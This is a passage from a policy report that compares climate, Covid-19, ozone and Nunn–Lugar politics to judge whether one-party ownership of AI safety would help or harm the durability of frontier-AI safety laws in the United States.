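| Senate, American Rescue Plan (Covid-19 relief), March 2021 | 50–49 | 100 |
| Senate, Inflation Reduction Act (climate and health), 2022 | 51–50 | 100 |
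| Senate, Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, 2022 | 69–27 | 56 |

### Climate change becomes a Democratic issue

When climate change first drew political attention, around 1990, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned, according to *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023). In 1997, senators from both parties voted 95–0 for a resolution that the United States should not join a climate treaty that required nothing of developing countries such as China.

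Voters divided by party later. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans thought human pollution was the main cause of global warming. By March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent, so the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about the problem, the lowest share Gallup had recorded. A survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about it.

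Climate policy divides the parties partly because of who would pay for it. Egan and Mullin point out that Republican voters are concentrated in places and jobs that depend on fossil fuels. The parties had also disagreed about the usual remedies, taxes and regulation, long before anyone applied them to carbon. Fossil fuel companies then spent decades working with conservative groups to oppose these remedies.

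Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on who delivered the warnings. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, then used software to track the content of news coverage over the same years. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. On this account, many Republicans became more doubtful because they kept hearing the warnings from politicians they disliked.

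The news data alone can't establish that. Democrats probably talk most about climate change when they are proposing climate laws, so Republicans may have been reacting to the laws. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans, and the results supported their interpretation. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the sample was not representative. The effect of seeing one message is also weak evidence of what decades of news would do.

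*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who took in more political news were more skeptical of climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A general distrust of science would not produce that pattern. Political leaders seem to have created much of the doubt about climate change, which suggests that they could do the same with a newer risk.

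### What became of the Democrats' climate law

Owning the issue did not at first help Democrats pass a law. In 2009 they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but more than one in six House Democrats voted against the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House only because eight Republicans voted for it. The bill died in the Senate, where Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were nearly as hard to persuade as Republicans.

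By 2022 the Democratic Party was far more united. Some of its seats in carbon-dependent areas had gone to Republicans, and unions and environmental groups fought each other less. Advocates of the Inflation Reduction Act used the special process for budget bills and worked to keep every Democratic senator rather than win Republican votes. One of those senators, Joe Manchin of coal-dependent West Virginia, extracted concessions that environmental justice groups opposed. Egan and Mullin call the act the most consequential federal climate law so far.

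Three years later, Republicans used the same process to cut it back in the 2025 budget law, from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

| Part of the 2022 law | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tax credits for buying electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 2025 |
| Tax credits for wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction before July 5, 2026, or that produce power before 2028 |
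| Tax credits for nuclear, geothermal and energy storage | Still available in full to projects that begin construction before 2034, with limits on foreign involvement |
| Tax credit for making clean energy parts | Cut by about half in projected cost |
| Tax credit for capturing carbon | Kept, and raised by roughly 40 percent for carbon that companies reuse |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, details these changes in *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026) and a companion note on vehicle credits.

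How much of the law survived depends on whether one counts tax credits, spending or programs. Legal Planet's *What We Know About Trump's Impact on Clean Energy* (2026) cites a Politico tally in which $115 billion in tax credits remained intact and about five times as much had been repealed or was being phased out. The administration had canceled about a third of the law's $145 billion in clean energy spending, according to the same tally. But Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, writes that the 2025 law rescinded the vast majority of the grant and loan programs. Congress can end a program after agencies have committed most of its money, which may explain some of the difference.

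The effects on clean energy were milder than the cuts themselves. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy published an estimate that 74 percent of the new clean power capacity expected under the 2022 law between 2025 and 2035 would still be built. Demand from data centers is one reason, according to Axios' *Clean energy hurt but resilient one year after GOP budget law* (2026). But companies canceled $57 billion of clean energy projects in 2025, compared with $11 billion in 2023, and Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) found that 64 percent of the investment canceled since July 2025 had lost some or all of its subsidy.

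Local interests protected the law less than its supporters had hoped. Egan and Mullin noted in 2023 that four solidly Republican states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) had 38 percent of the country's clean power capacity, and they expected Republicans to weigh the jobs in that industry against the party's skepticism. Congressional Republicans did save many credits, but wind and solar, the industries those four states had built, lost the most. Nuclear and geothermal power, which Republicans had never treated as Democratic causes, kept their subsidies.

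Climate regulation did worse than climate subsidies. Congress never specifically directed an agency to limit greenhouse gases from motor vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Those limits rested on a 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that these gases endanger public health. Under Trump, the EPA withdrew that finding in February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles. The repeal took effect in April, and opponents are challenging it in federal court, according to Chemnick's *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026).

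### Covid-19 divides the parties within months

The Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to Merkley and Stecula, argues that people are badly equipped to respond to a threat as dispersed and costly as climate change. It suggests that an external attack or a virus can produce some consensus, at least for a while. Covid-19 did produce consensus, but only briefly.

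In mid-March 2020, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans told Pew that the coronavirus was a major threat to the health of the US population. By July the shares were 85 and 46 percent. Both parties had become more worried, but the gap between them had grown from 26 points to 39.

Politicians in the two parties had already begun to describe different problems. Green and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, analyzed tweets that members of Congress posted in the first weeks of the pandemic. Democrats discussed the crisis more often and stressed the danger to public health and workers, while Republicans stressed China and businesses. The parties' candidates differ in a similar way when they talk about AI. The parties still agreed on relief spending in March 2020, when the Senate passed the CARES Act 96–0. A year later no Republican voted for President Biden's relief law,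 although that vote was as much about the size of government spending as about the virus.

People's behavior followed party lines too. *Partisan differences in physical distancing* (Gollwitzer et al., 2020) used phone location data to show that counties that had voted for Trump reduced their movement and visits less than other counties that spring. In September 2021, 92 percent of Democrats but only 56 percent of Republicans told Gallup they had received a vaccine dose. Trump had reason to claim credit for the vaccine because his administration had paid to develop it, but a crowd of his supporters in Alabama booed when he recommended it in August 2021. Party leaders evidently can't always reverse a reaction they helped to start.

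The split probably led to more deaths. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration. Before all adults could get a Covid vaccine, excess death rates in the two parties were similar. Afterward, through December 2021, the rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans. The study had no data on which individuals were vaccinated, but the gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

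The reaction also outlasted the emergency. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers, KFF Health News reported, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring employees of large companies to be vaccinated or tested. Distrust then spread to older vaccines. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of Republicans who thought parents should be able to refuse routine vaccines for schoolchildren rose from 20 to 44 percent, according to surveys by Pew and KFF. Both parties had accepted school vaccination for decades, and a party fight over AI could likewise damage measures that both now accept, such as government testing for security risks.

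### Why the ozone layer stayed a shared problem

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Many American shoppers gave up CFC sprays before the government banned most of them in 1978. The shoppers' response suggests that concern was widespread, but a poll would be stronger evidence of whether the parties agreed. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 1998.

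Some officials in the Reagan administration opposed the treaty. Reagan, a conservative Republican, overruled them, so Republican voters heard the case for it from their own president. Scientists gave most of the warnings, and no Democratic politician became the cause's best-known advocate.

It also helped that few companies stood to lose. Five American firms made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them. The industry had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it accepted international limits, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise impose stricter ones alone. DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements. For most people, the change meant that their refrigerators used a different gas. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so its members had less reason to fear that production would move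 abroad.

A later vote shows how much a problem's label affects party support. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which extends the same treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that had replaced CFCs. They do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so senators were now voting on climate change. All 48 Democrats who voted were in favor, while Republicans split 21 to 27. Still, 44 percent of Republicans is a high share for a climate treaty. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they were again ready to sell the substitutes.

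An even closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk may be the program that Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, created in 1991 to secure and destroy weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The harm they feared was enormous but had not happened, and few voters were asking for action. An earlier proposal had failed because it looked like foreign aid in a recession. After experts briefed senators on the danger of stray nuclear weapons, the Senate approved the new version 86–8. The program helped deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads. It cost American companies nothing and attracted little public attention, so neither party gained much by attacking it.

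### Where the comparisons with AI break down

| | Climate change | Covid-19 | Ozone layer | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Energy users and fossil fuel workers, many in Republican areas | Nearly everyone | A few chemical companies and their customers | A few AI companies under a testing law; many more people under a long pause |
| How visible the harm is | Gradual, and hard to see in any one event | Deaths reported every day | Measurable, with few identifiable victims | Warning incidents, but no catastrophe |
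| How concentrated the industry is | Low | High for vaccines, but the rules covered most workplaces | Very high | High |
| Worry in both parties | Early on, but now rare among Republicans | Early on, with a growing gap | Apparently | Yes, though few voters rank it first |

Climate change is the most worrying precedent because Trump has already called both it and AI risk hoaxes and blamed Democrats for them. If Merkley and Stecula are right, speeches by Bernie Sanders could make some Republicans less concerned about losing control of AI. But Republicans have less at stake in AI regulation. A testing law would not raise the price of gasoline or close a mine, and several of the companies it would bind are in California. Most Republicans also still say AI is moving too fast, whereas barely half blamed humans for global warming even in 2001.

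Covid-19 is a warning that a disaster may not unite the parties. An AI-enabled attack would probably alarm nearly everyone at first, but politicians could soon disagree over whether to blame China, the companies or the administration, and over what to restrict. The pandemic is a poor guide to how people would respond to a law requiring companies to test their models, because pandemic rules included school closures and vaccine mandates, while model testing doesn't require anyone to change their daily life.

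The ozone treaty is most useful as a model for AI because both industries have few producers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so regulators would know whom to inspect. The comparison is poor when it comes to substitutes. DuPont could replace CFCs with other products and stay in business, but frontier AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no one can yet sell a model that is equally capable and known to be safe. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for requiring tests and incident reports, which let companies keep selling, than for banning superintelligence. Scientists could also measure ozone loss, whereas AI researchers still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

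The Nunn–Lugar program shows that Congress can pay to prevent a disaster that voters seldom think about, but it placed no duties on American industry. Government-funded testing or better security at AI laboratories would resemble it more than a licensing law would. Low visibility also protected the program from party conflict, and that is hard to recover for AI now that a president has posted about the danger and super PACs spend millions on elections.

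Narrower measures may still avoid the partisan fight. Egan and Mullin describe how Ron DeSantis committed billions of dollars to flood protection and wetlands in Florida while blocking limits on emissions and avoiding the words "climate change". A Republican who won't discuss human extinction could similarly vote to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-enabled attacks. That would reduce some of the damage from dangerous models but wouldn't change how companies build them.

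## Does ownership by one party help or damage lasting safety law?

If one party came to own AI safety, it would probably work harder to pass safety laws, but the other party would have more reason to undo them. Research on older American laws supports both expectations, with some exceptions. Whether ownership would help overall depends on how strong a law one party could produce compared with a bipartisan effort, and how likely each law is to pass. Timing matters too, because even a law that would last for decades is of little use if it passes after a disaster.

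### What a party does for an issue it owns

The best argument for ownership is that parties in power pass more laws and spend more money on the issues they own, as Egan found in *How Issue Ownership Distorts American Politics* (2013). That matters because Congress has room for few priorities. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) used leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for favored bills to identify 312 priorities that majority parties announced from 1985 to 2024, or about 16 per two-year Congress. Of these, 152 led to a new law. Leaders probably pick subjects that already have some chance, so a place on the list doesn't by itself give a bill even odds of becoming law. Still, if Democrats give AI safety one of the first ten House bill numbers in January 2027, that will be better evidence of commitment than more speeches.

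An issue can have support from both parties and still end up with weak rules. In a survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, 96 percent supported careful management of AI, but only 45 percent said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. That was the second most popular proposal in the survey, and support for it did not differ significantly between the parties. Many legislators evidently agreed with the goal but hesitated to impose requirements on companies.

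A party that owns the issue has supporters who will push it past that point and keep working after the vote. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, made this argument on a Niskanen Center podcast. Activists watch how agencies carry out a law and lobby for it when opponents attack it, so a party needs them to like what it passes.

Ownership by one party might help produce a law with cross-party support. CFC makers accepted international limits partly because they feared stricter American ones. AI companies might likewise accept mandatory testing sooner if a party with a real chance of winning power were promising a ban.

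But Egan also found that owning an issue doesn't make a party better at solving it, so more AI laws would not necessarily make AI less dangerous. Activists might prefer a sweeping ban to a dull testing program, even if the program would catch more of the dangerous models, and a party that owned the issue would find it hard to refuse the activists.

### How Congress undoes its own laws

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal programs after Congress created them and found that terminations and restructurings were common, contrary to the frequent claim that government programs never die. They argue that a Congress is most likely to kill, cut or transform a program when its party makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the program.

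Patashnik gave the study's figures on the podcast. During its first decade, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of changing or ending, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent of programs end within twenty years. Programs that survive their first ten years are much safer, probably because they have had time to build a constituency.

LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that Congress was most likely to repeal laws when the majority party was ideologically united and had come to power after a long time in the minority. The finding comes from a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead built from historical newspapers and reference works. They used survival analysis to estimate how long laws last.

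Party unity and time out of power each strengthened the other's effect on repeal. When Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one standard deviation increase in their unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

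A hostile majority may not be enough to repeal a law. Republicans promised for years to repeal Obamacare, the health insurance law that Democrats passed in 2010, but failed in 2017 even though they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead attribute the failure to disagreement among Republicans. But Patashnik points out that Congress did repeal several of the parts that economists had considered most important for controlling costs, including a tax on expensive health plans.

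Support from both parties seems to give a law some protection from repeal. Patashnik reports that Ragusa and Birkhead found Congress more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, regardless of the total number of votes. A party that united against a law often stays angry about it, and parties are good at organizing opposition.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) seems to contradict this. It found that laws from diverse political coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones, which can protect their policies from later change. But it looked at divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate when a law passed, not at how many members of each party voted for it. A unified government can write a law that also wins votes from the minority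 party.

They also studied amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. If Congress amended a modest AI disclosure law to require testing, the original bargain would have proved less durable, but supporters of AI safety would welcome the change. Some amendments may even be necessary, because a threshold such as the 10²⁶ computing operations in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill will cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper.

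Broad support at the start doesn't guarantee that a law will last, either. In 1988 large majorities of both parties voted to expand Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, to cover catastrophic illness. Congress repealed the expansion the next year, after many of the people it was meant to help objected to paying for it.

Patashnik puts more weight on who comes to depend on a law. Laws last longer when companies or consumers make investments they can't easily reverse, and when opponents become weaker or more divided. He considers a law vulnerable if it spreads its benefits thinly across the public while imposing large, immediate costs on a few groups. A testing law for frontier AI fits that description closely. Everyone might be a little safer, but nobody could point to an accident it had prevented, and a handful of very rich companies would bear the cost.

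### How often one party passes a major law alone

Majority parties in Congress rarely pass laws on their priorities alone. When they succeeded, they did so without significant minority support only 14 percent of the time, according to Curry and Lee. More than half the time, they started with a strongly partisan proposal and dropped contentious parts to win minority votes. Curry and Lee found no trend in these figures since the 1980s, even though the parties have moved much further apart.

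They list seven clear one-party victories from 2009 to 2025, counting as one the 14 measures that canceled Obama-era regulations. In every case, one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Six relied on special procedures that don't require 60 Senate votes, usually the one for budget bills.

The budget procedure would be hard to use for AI safety, for the same reason that Ted Cruz had to tie the moratorium on state AI laws to broadband money. Democrats could probably use a budget bill to fund model testing but would have trouble using one to require it.

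The Dodd–Frank Act, the exception among the seven, is the closest precedent for an AI safety law. It tightened the rules for banks after the financial crisis. Democrats passed it in 2010 without any special procedure, with 59 Senate seats and the help of a few Republicans.

Laws passed by one party have a mixed record. Republicans cut back the 2022 climate law's tax credits after three years, although businesses and consumers had already committed billions of dollars because of them. But the tax cuts that Republicans passed alone in 2017 survived a period of Democratic control, and Republicans renewed them in 2025. If all of the expiring provisions had lapsed, about 80 percent of Americans would have paid more tax, and Curry and Lee think that even Democrats would probably have seen that as a problem. Ending a safety test would hurt almost nobody right away, so a one-party AI law would lack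 the protection that the tax cuts had.

Curry and Lee suggest the climate credits might have survived better if Republicans had helped write them. That is plausible but hard to test, since Republicans might have refused to support any version.

### What has lasted in AI policy so far

The record for AI is short, and the federal part consists mostly of executive actions, which are much easier to undo than laws. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

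New presidents often revoke orders from the other party, so the revocation of this one is weak evidence about how long a law would last. The order's breadth may have made it more likely to be revoked. It covered civil rights, workers and immigration as well as dangerous models, so a Republican who disliked one of those parts had a reason to reject all of it.

The Biden administration also created the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and develops guidance. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson and colleagues mention the new name as one sign that AI policy was becoming more contested. The office's survival also suggests that an office can continue after the party that created it loses power. In 2025 the center evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, work that a Republican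 administration could present as part of the competition with China.

The institute probably survived because it worked with companies by agreement and could not force them to do anything, so the industry had little reason to want it gone. Its technical skills were also useful to a president with different priorities. Its survival is good news for people who want the government to understand frontier AI, but less so for people who want binding rules, because Trump revoked the reporting duty and kept the office that depended on cooperation.

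He has since added to the voluntary approach. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a White House accord in September 2026 that emphasizes company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began the discussions and circulated some of the language. The accord allows for later legislation but creates no regulator. Because it relies on promises, a company could abandon it about as easily as a future president could.

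Legislators in California, New York and Illinois are unlikely to repeal their frontier safety laws while Democrats control all three states, but the Trump administration can pressure them. Colorado's retreat from its AI Act showed that a state law can lose important duties even if the party that passed it stays in power.

Party loyalty explains only part of this pressure. The White House also opposed a Republican's safety bill in Utah, while many Republican governors and state legislators defended the states' power to regulate AI. So even a law that Democrats passed alone can have allies in both parties when Congress threatens to override it. But those allies may not care much about the law itself. A governor who wants to stop Congress from overriding state law in Texas or Florida may not mind if California repeals its own safety rules.

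### A Democratic Congress and a Republican veto

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills (Revell 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, which would bring them to about 54. Even voting together, they would need about 6 Republican senators to end debate on most bills and about 13 to override a veto.

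A party-line safety bill therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. Voting on one could still be useful, because it would commit Democrats to a text and give supporters a finished proposal for the next time they have a chance to pass it. But the vote could also lead Republican voters to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, years before Democrats could pass the laws that might make that association worthwhile.

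Democrats will have other ways to act. Franzen mentions investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block presidential nominees. Democrats could use hearings to make companies explain what went wrong in incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and a spending bill to protect the testing center's budget. They could also attach a safety measure to the annual defense bill, which Trump would be reluctant to veto over a single provision. But negotiators have removed AI measures from that bill before.

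Any safety law that Trump signed would come from a divided government, one of the conditions that Maltzman and Shipan linked to later amendment. Supporters of AI safety might accept the prospect of amendment if they expected to strengthen the law after 2028. Republicans who had voted for a modest framework would also find it harder to argue that AI safety law was a Democratic invention.

If Democrats passed a strong law alone in 2029, its survival would depend partly on how united Republicans were when they returned to power. Republicans now disagree about AI regulation, as they did about replacing Obamacare, but several more years of clear cues from party leaders could unite them.

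### A calculation over twelve years

A simple example with invented numbers can make the trade-off clearer. Suppose a shared law has a 3 percent chance of repeal each year, while a one-party law has a 15 percent chance. Each law stays in force for its first year and then faces that risk at the end of every year. Over 12 years, a law with yearly repeal risk r is in force for an average of

E = 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)¹¹ = [1 − (1 − r)¹²] / r

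years. For the shared law this is (1 − 0.694)/0.03, or 10.2 years. For the one-party law it is (1 − 0.142)/0.15, or 5.7 years.

A law also has to pass. If p is its chance of passing and s is the protection it gives in each year it is in force, its expected protection is p × s × E. If the two laws are equally strong, the one-party law gives more expected protection only if it is more than 10.2/5.7, or about 1.8, times as likely to pass. If the shared law had a 20 percent chance, the one-party law would need at least 36 percent. If the shared law's chance were above 56 percent, no one-party law of equal strength could give more expected protection, because it would need a chance above 100 percent.

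The table changes one assumption at a time. Protection is in years, and a law that is twice as strong counts double.

| Assumption | Shared law | One-party law | Times as likely the one-party law must be to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.2 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| One-party law is twice as strong | 10.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Only the first 3 years matter | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Only the 12th year matters | 0.72 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
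| Shared law passes 4 years later | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Yearly repeal risks are 1 and 5 percent | 11.4 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Repeal can happen only every 4 years, with the same total risk | 10.7 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

If the one-party law were strong enough to give twice as much protection each year, it would be the better choice even if it were slightly less likely to pass. The difference could be that large if, for instance, one law let the government stop a dangerous release and the other only required companies to publish a safety plan. But nobody has measured how much either kind of law reduces the risk of catastrophe, so s is the least certain number in the calculation.

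How much durability matters also depends on when the danger comes. It matters little over the next three years, because either law would probably survive them. In the twelfth year, the shared law is more than four times as likely to be in force. Someone who agrees with Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade should therefore worry less about repeal and more about passing an adequate law soon. There is more reason to wait for Republican support if one expects the greatest danger in the late 2030s.

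The original example may exaggerate the advantage of a shared law. Its 15 percent yearly risk of repeal is far above the 1 percent rate at which federal programs end outright in their first decade, though a law that one party has promised to repeal probably faces more risk than the average program. The risk also varies from year to year, because a president who signs a law will usually veto its repeal. It is greatest after a change of president, so a one-party law has a few fairly safe years in which to find supporters.

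But a law can stop working long before Congress repeals it. A hostile president can appoint people who won't carry it out, and Congress can cut the budget of the agency that enforces it. If those things happened to the one-party law more often, its 5.7 years would include some when it was still law but had no practical effect.

The calculation also treats the two laws as independent, although work on one affects the other. A party-line campaign could drive away Republicans who might have supported a shared law, or it could frighten the industry into accepting one. We can't tell from research on repeal which effect would be larger for AI.

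In Congress, a one-party law would struggle to meet the test even if it were fairly strong, because it faces Trump's veto until 2029 and the Senate's 60-vote rule after that. But in a state, a party that controls the legislature and the governorship can pass a strong law at once and may keep control for years. California Democrats have little reason to wait for Republican votes they don't need, unless those votes would help protect the law from Washington.

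### Ways to keep safety policy shared

Supporters of AI safety can try to keep both parties involved by describing the problem in terms that neither party already owns. For example, nobody can yet reliably predict what a new frontier model will do, and a bill based on that fact would avoid most existing party fights. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness can help a first regulation pass, although it may make the law harder to carry out.

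Idaho's bill passed unanimously, but without its original test for bias. The sponsor of a frontier AI bill may likewise have to give up the duty to stop an unsafe release, even if the bill keeps its safety title. Sponsors also can't control how opponents describe the problem. In a single day of social media posts, Trump connected AI risk to climate change, one of the most partisan subjects in the country.

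Expert witnesses may help legislators see a bill as something other than a party fight. In the survey of state legislators, both parties ranked academics third among groups to consult about AI's effects on security and economic competition, slightly lower than they ranked them on ethical and social questions. That suggests some willingness to listen to academics, even on subjects where Republicans also want to hear from companies.

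But experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and many of those who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. Trump's allies have already used those ties to dismiss the warnings as a publicity campaign. The parties differ most on who should pay for tests and whether a federal agency should be able to block a product, and scientists have no special authority on those questions. During Covid-19, the parties diverged despite constant expert advice.

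Paired sponsors give voters of both parties a reason to consider a bill. This can work even on a bitterly partisan subject such as election law. After Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, both parties saw a need to repair the 1887 law on counting electoral votes. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led a group of 16 senators who limited their bill to that law and left out disputes over voting rights and campaign finance. A broader House bill won only 10 Republican votes. Congress passed a version close to the Senate's in December 2022, as part of a spending package.

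Curry and Lee also describe the opposite method, in which negotiators add each party's priorities to a bill. The CARES Act, the largest Covid-19 relief law of 2020, grew this way from about $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion. An AI bill might combine mandatory safety tests, which more Democrats than Republicans want, with the chip controls that Republican security hawks want. Democrats already support most of those controls, so Republicans might ask for something else as well.

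Both methods have limits for AI. The election reform cost no industry any money, whereas the largest AI companies would have a strong interest in removing the costliest part of a safety bill. The FRONTIER Act's Republican and Democratic sponsors agreed to limit some state laws in return for federal duties. A bipartisan bill can still remove more protection than it adds.

Donors can also fund candidates of both parties, so that a future safety bill has Republican supporters. Public First tried this in 2026, and most of the Republicans it backed lost, but a Democratic wave year was a poor test of the strategy. The group would probably have done better to back Republicans in primaries for safe seats, where the primary effectively decides who wins the seat.

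Winning the seat would not guarantee lasting support for safety law. Most of the group's ads avoided AI, so the candidates it helped made no public promise that voters could hold them to. A donor can also do little for a Republican member whose vote for a safety law angers the president. And because much of the money came from Anthropic, opponents can easily portray its allies as servants of one company.

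The research on durability most supports a slower approach, which is to give firms and agencies a reason to defend the law. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik said Medicaid helped save Obamacare because millions of people depended on it and many governors, hospitals and insurers had a stake in it. The FRONTIER Act could create a small constituency of this kind among the licensed evaluators who would assess the large developers every six months. Developers that had built testing teams might also prefer to keep a national standard that applied to their rivals.

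These defenders would have their own interests. An evaluator paid by developers would want regular tests but might not want difficult ones, because a developer could switch to another evaluator. Large companies might defend only the rules that smaller competitors found hard to meet. Legislators could reduce the evaluators' conflict of interest by having a public agency assign each developer an evaluator and set the fee, though developers would probably resist that.

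A law's constituency also takes time to form. Obamacare was especially vulnerable in its early years, partly because some costs were visible at once while several of its main benefits began three or four years later. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, so until then few auditors will have a stake in keeping the law. Paying for trial audits sooner would help build that support.

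Patashnik advises that legislators can safely make a benefit temporary if a well-organized group will quickly demand its renewal, as older people would with dental coverage. If the beneficiaries are scattered, he says, the law needs at least ten years. The beneficiaries of AI testing are scattered, so an expiry date would be a serious concession, even though it might look like a reasonable compromise on a fast-changing technology. Congress could instead keep the duty to test in place and require an agency to review the technical thresholds every year.

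All of these methods can win votes by removing what the other side dislikes, and in AI safety that is often the binding duty. A weak first law does the least damage if it leaves room for a stronger one. It might require incident reports, pay for government testing and let states go further, as Lori Trahan's proposal for floor preemption would. A weak federal law that stopped states from going further would be much harder to improve, because AI companies would have a strong reason to defend it.
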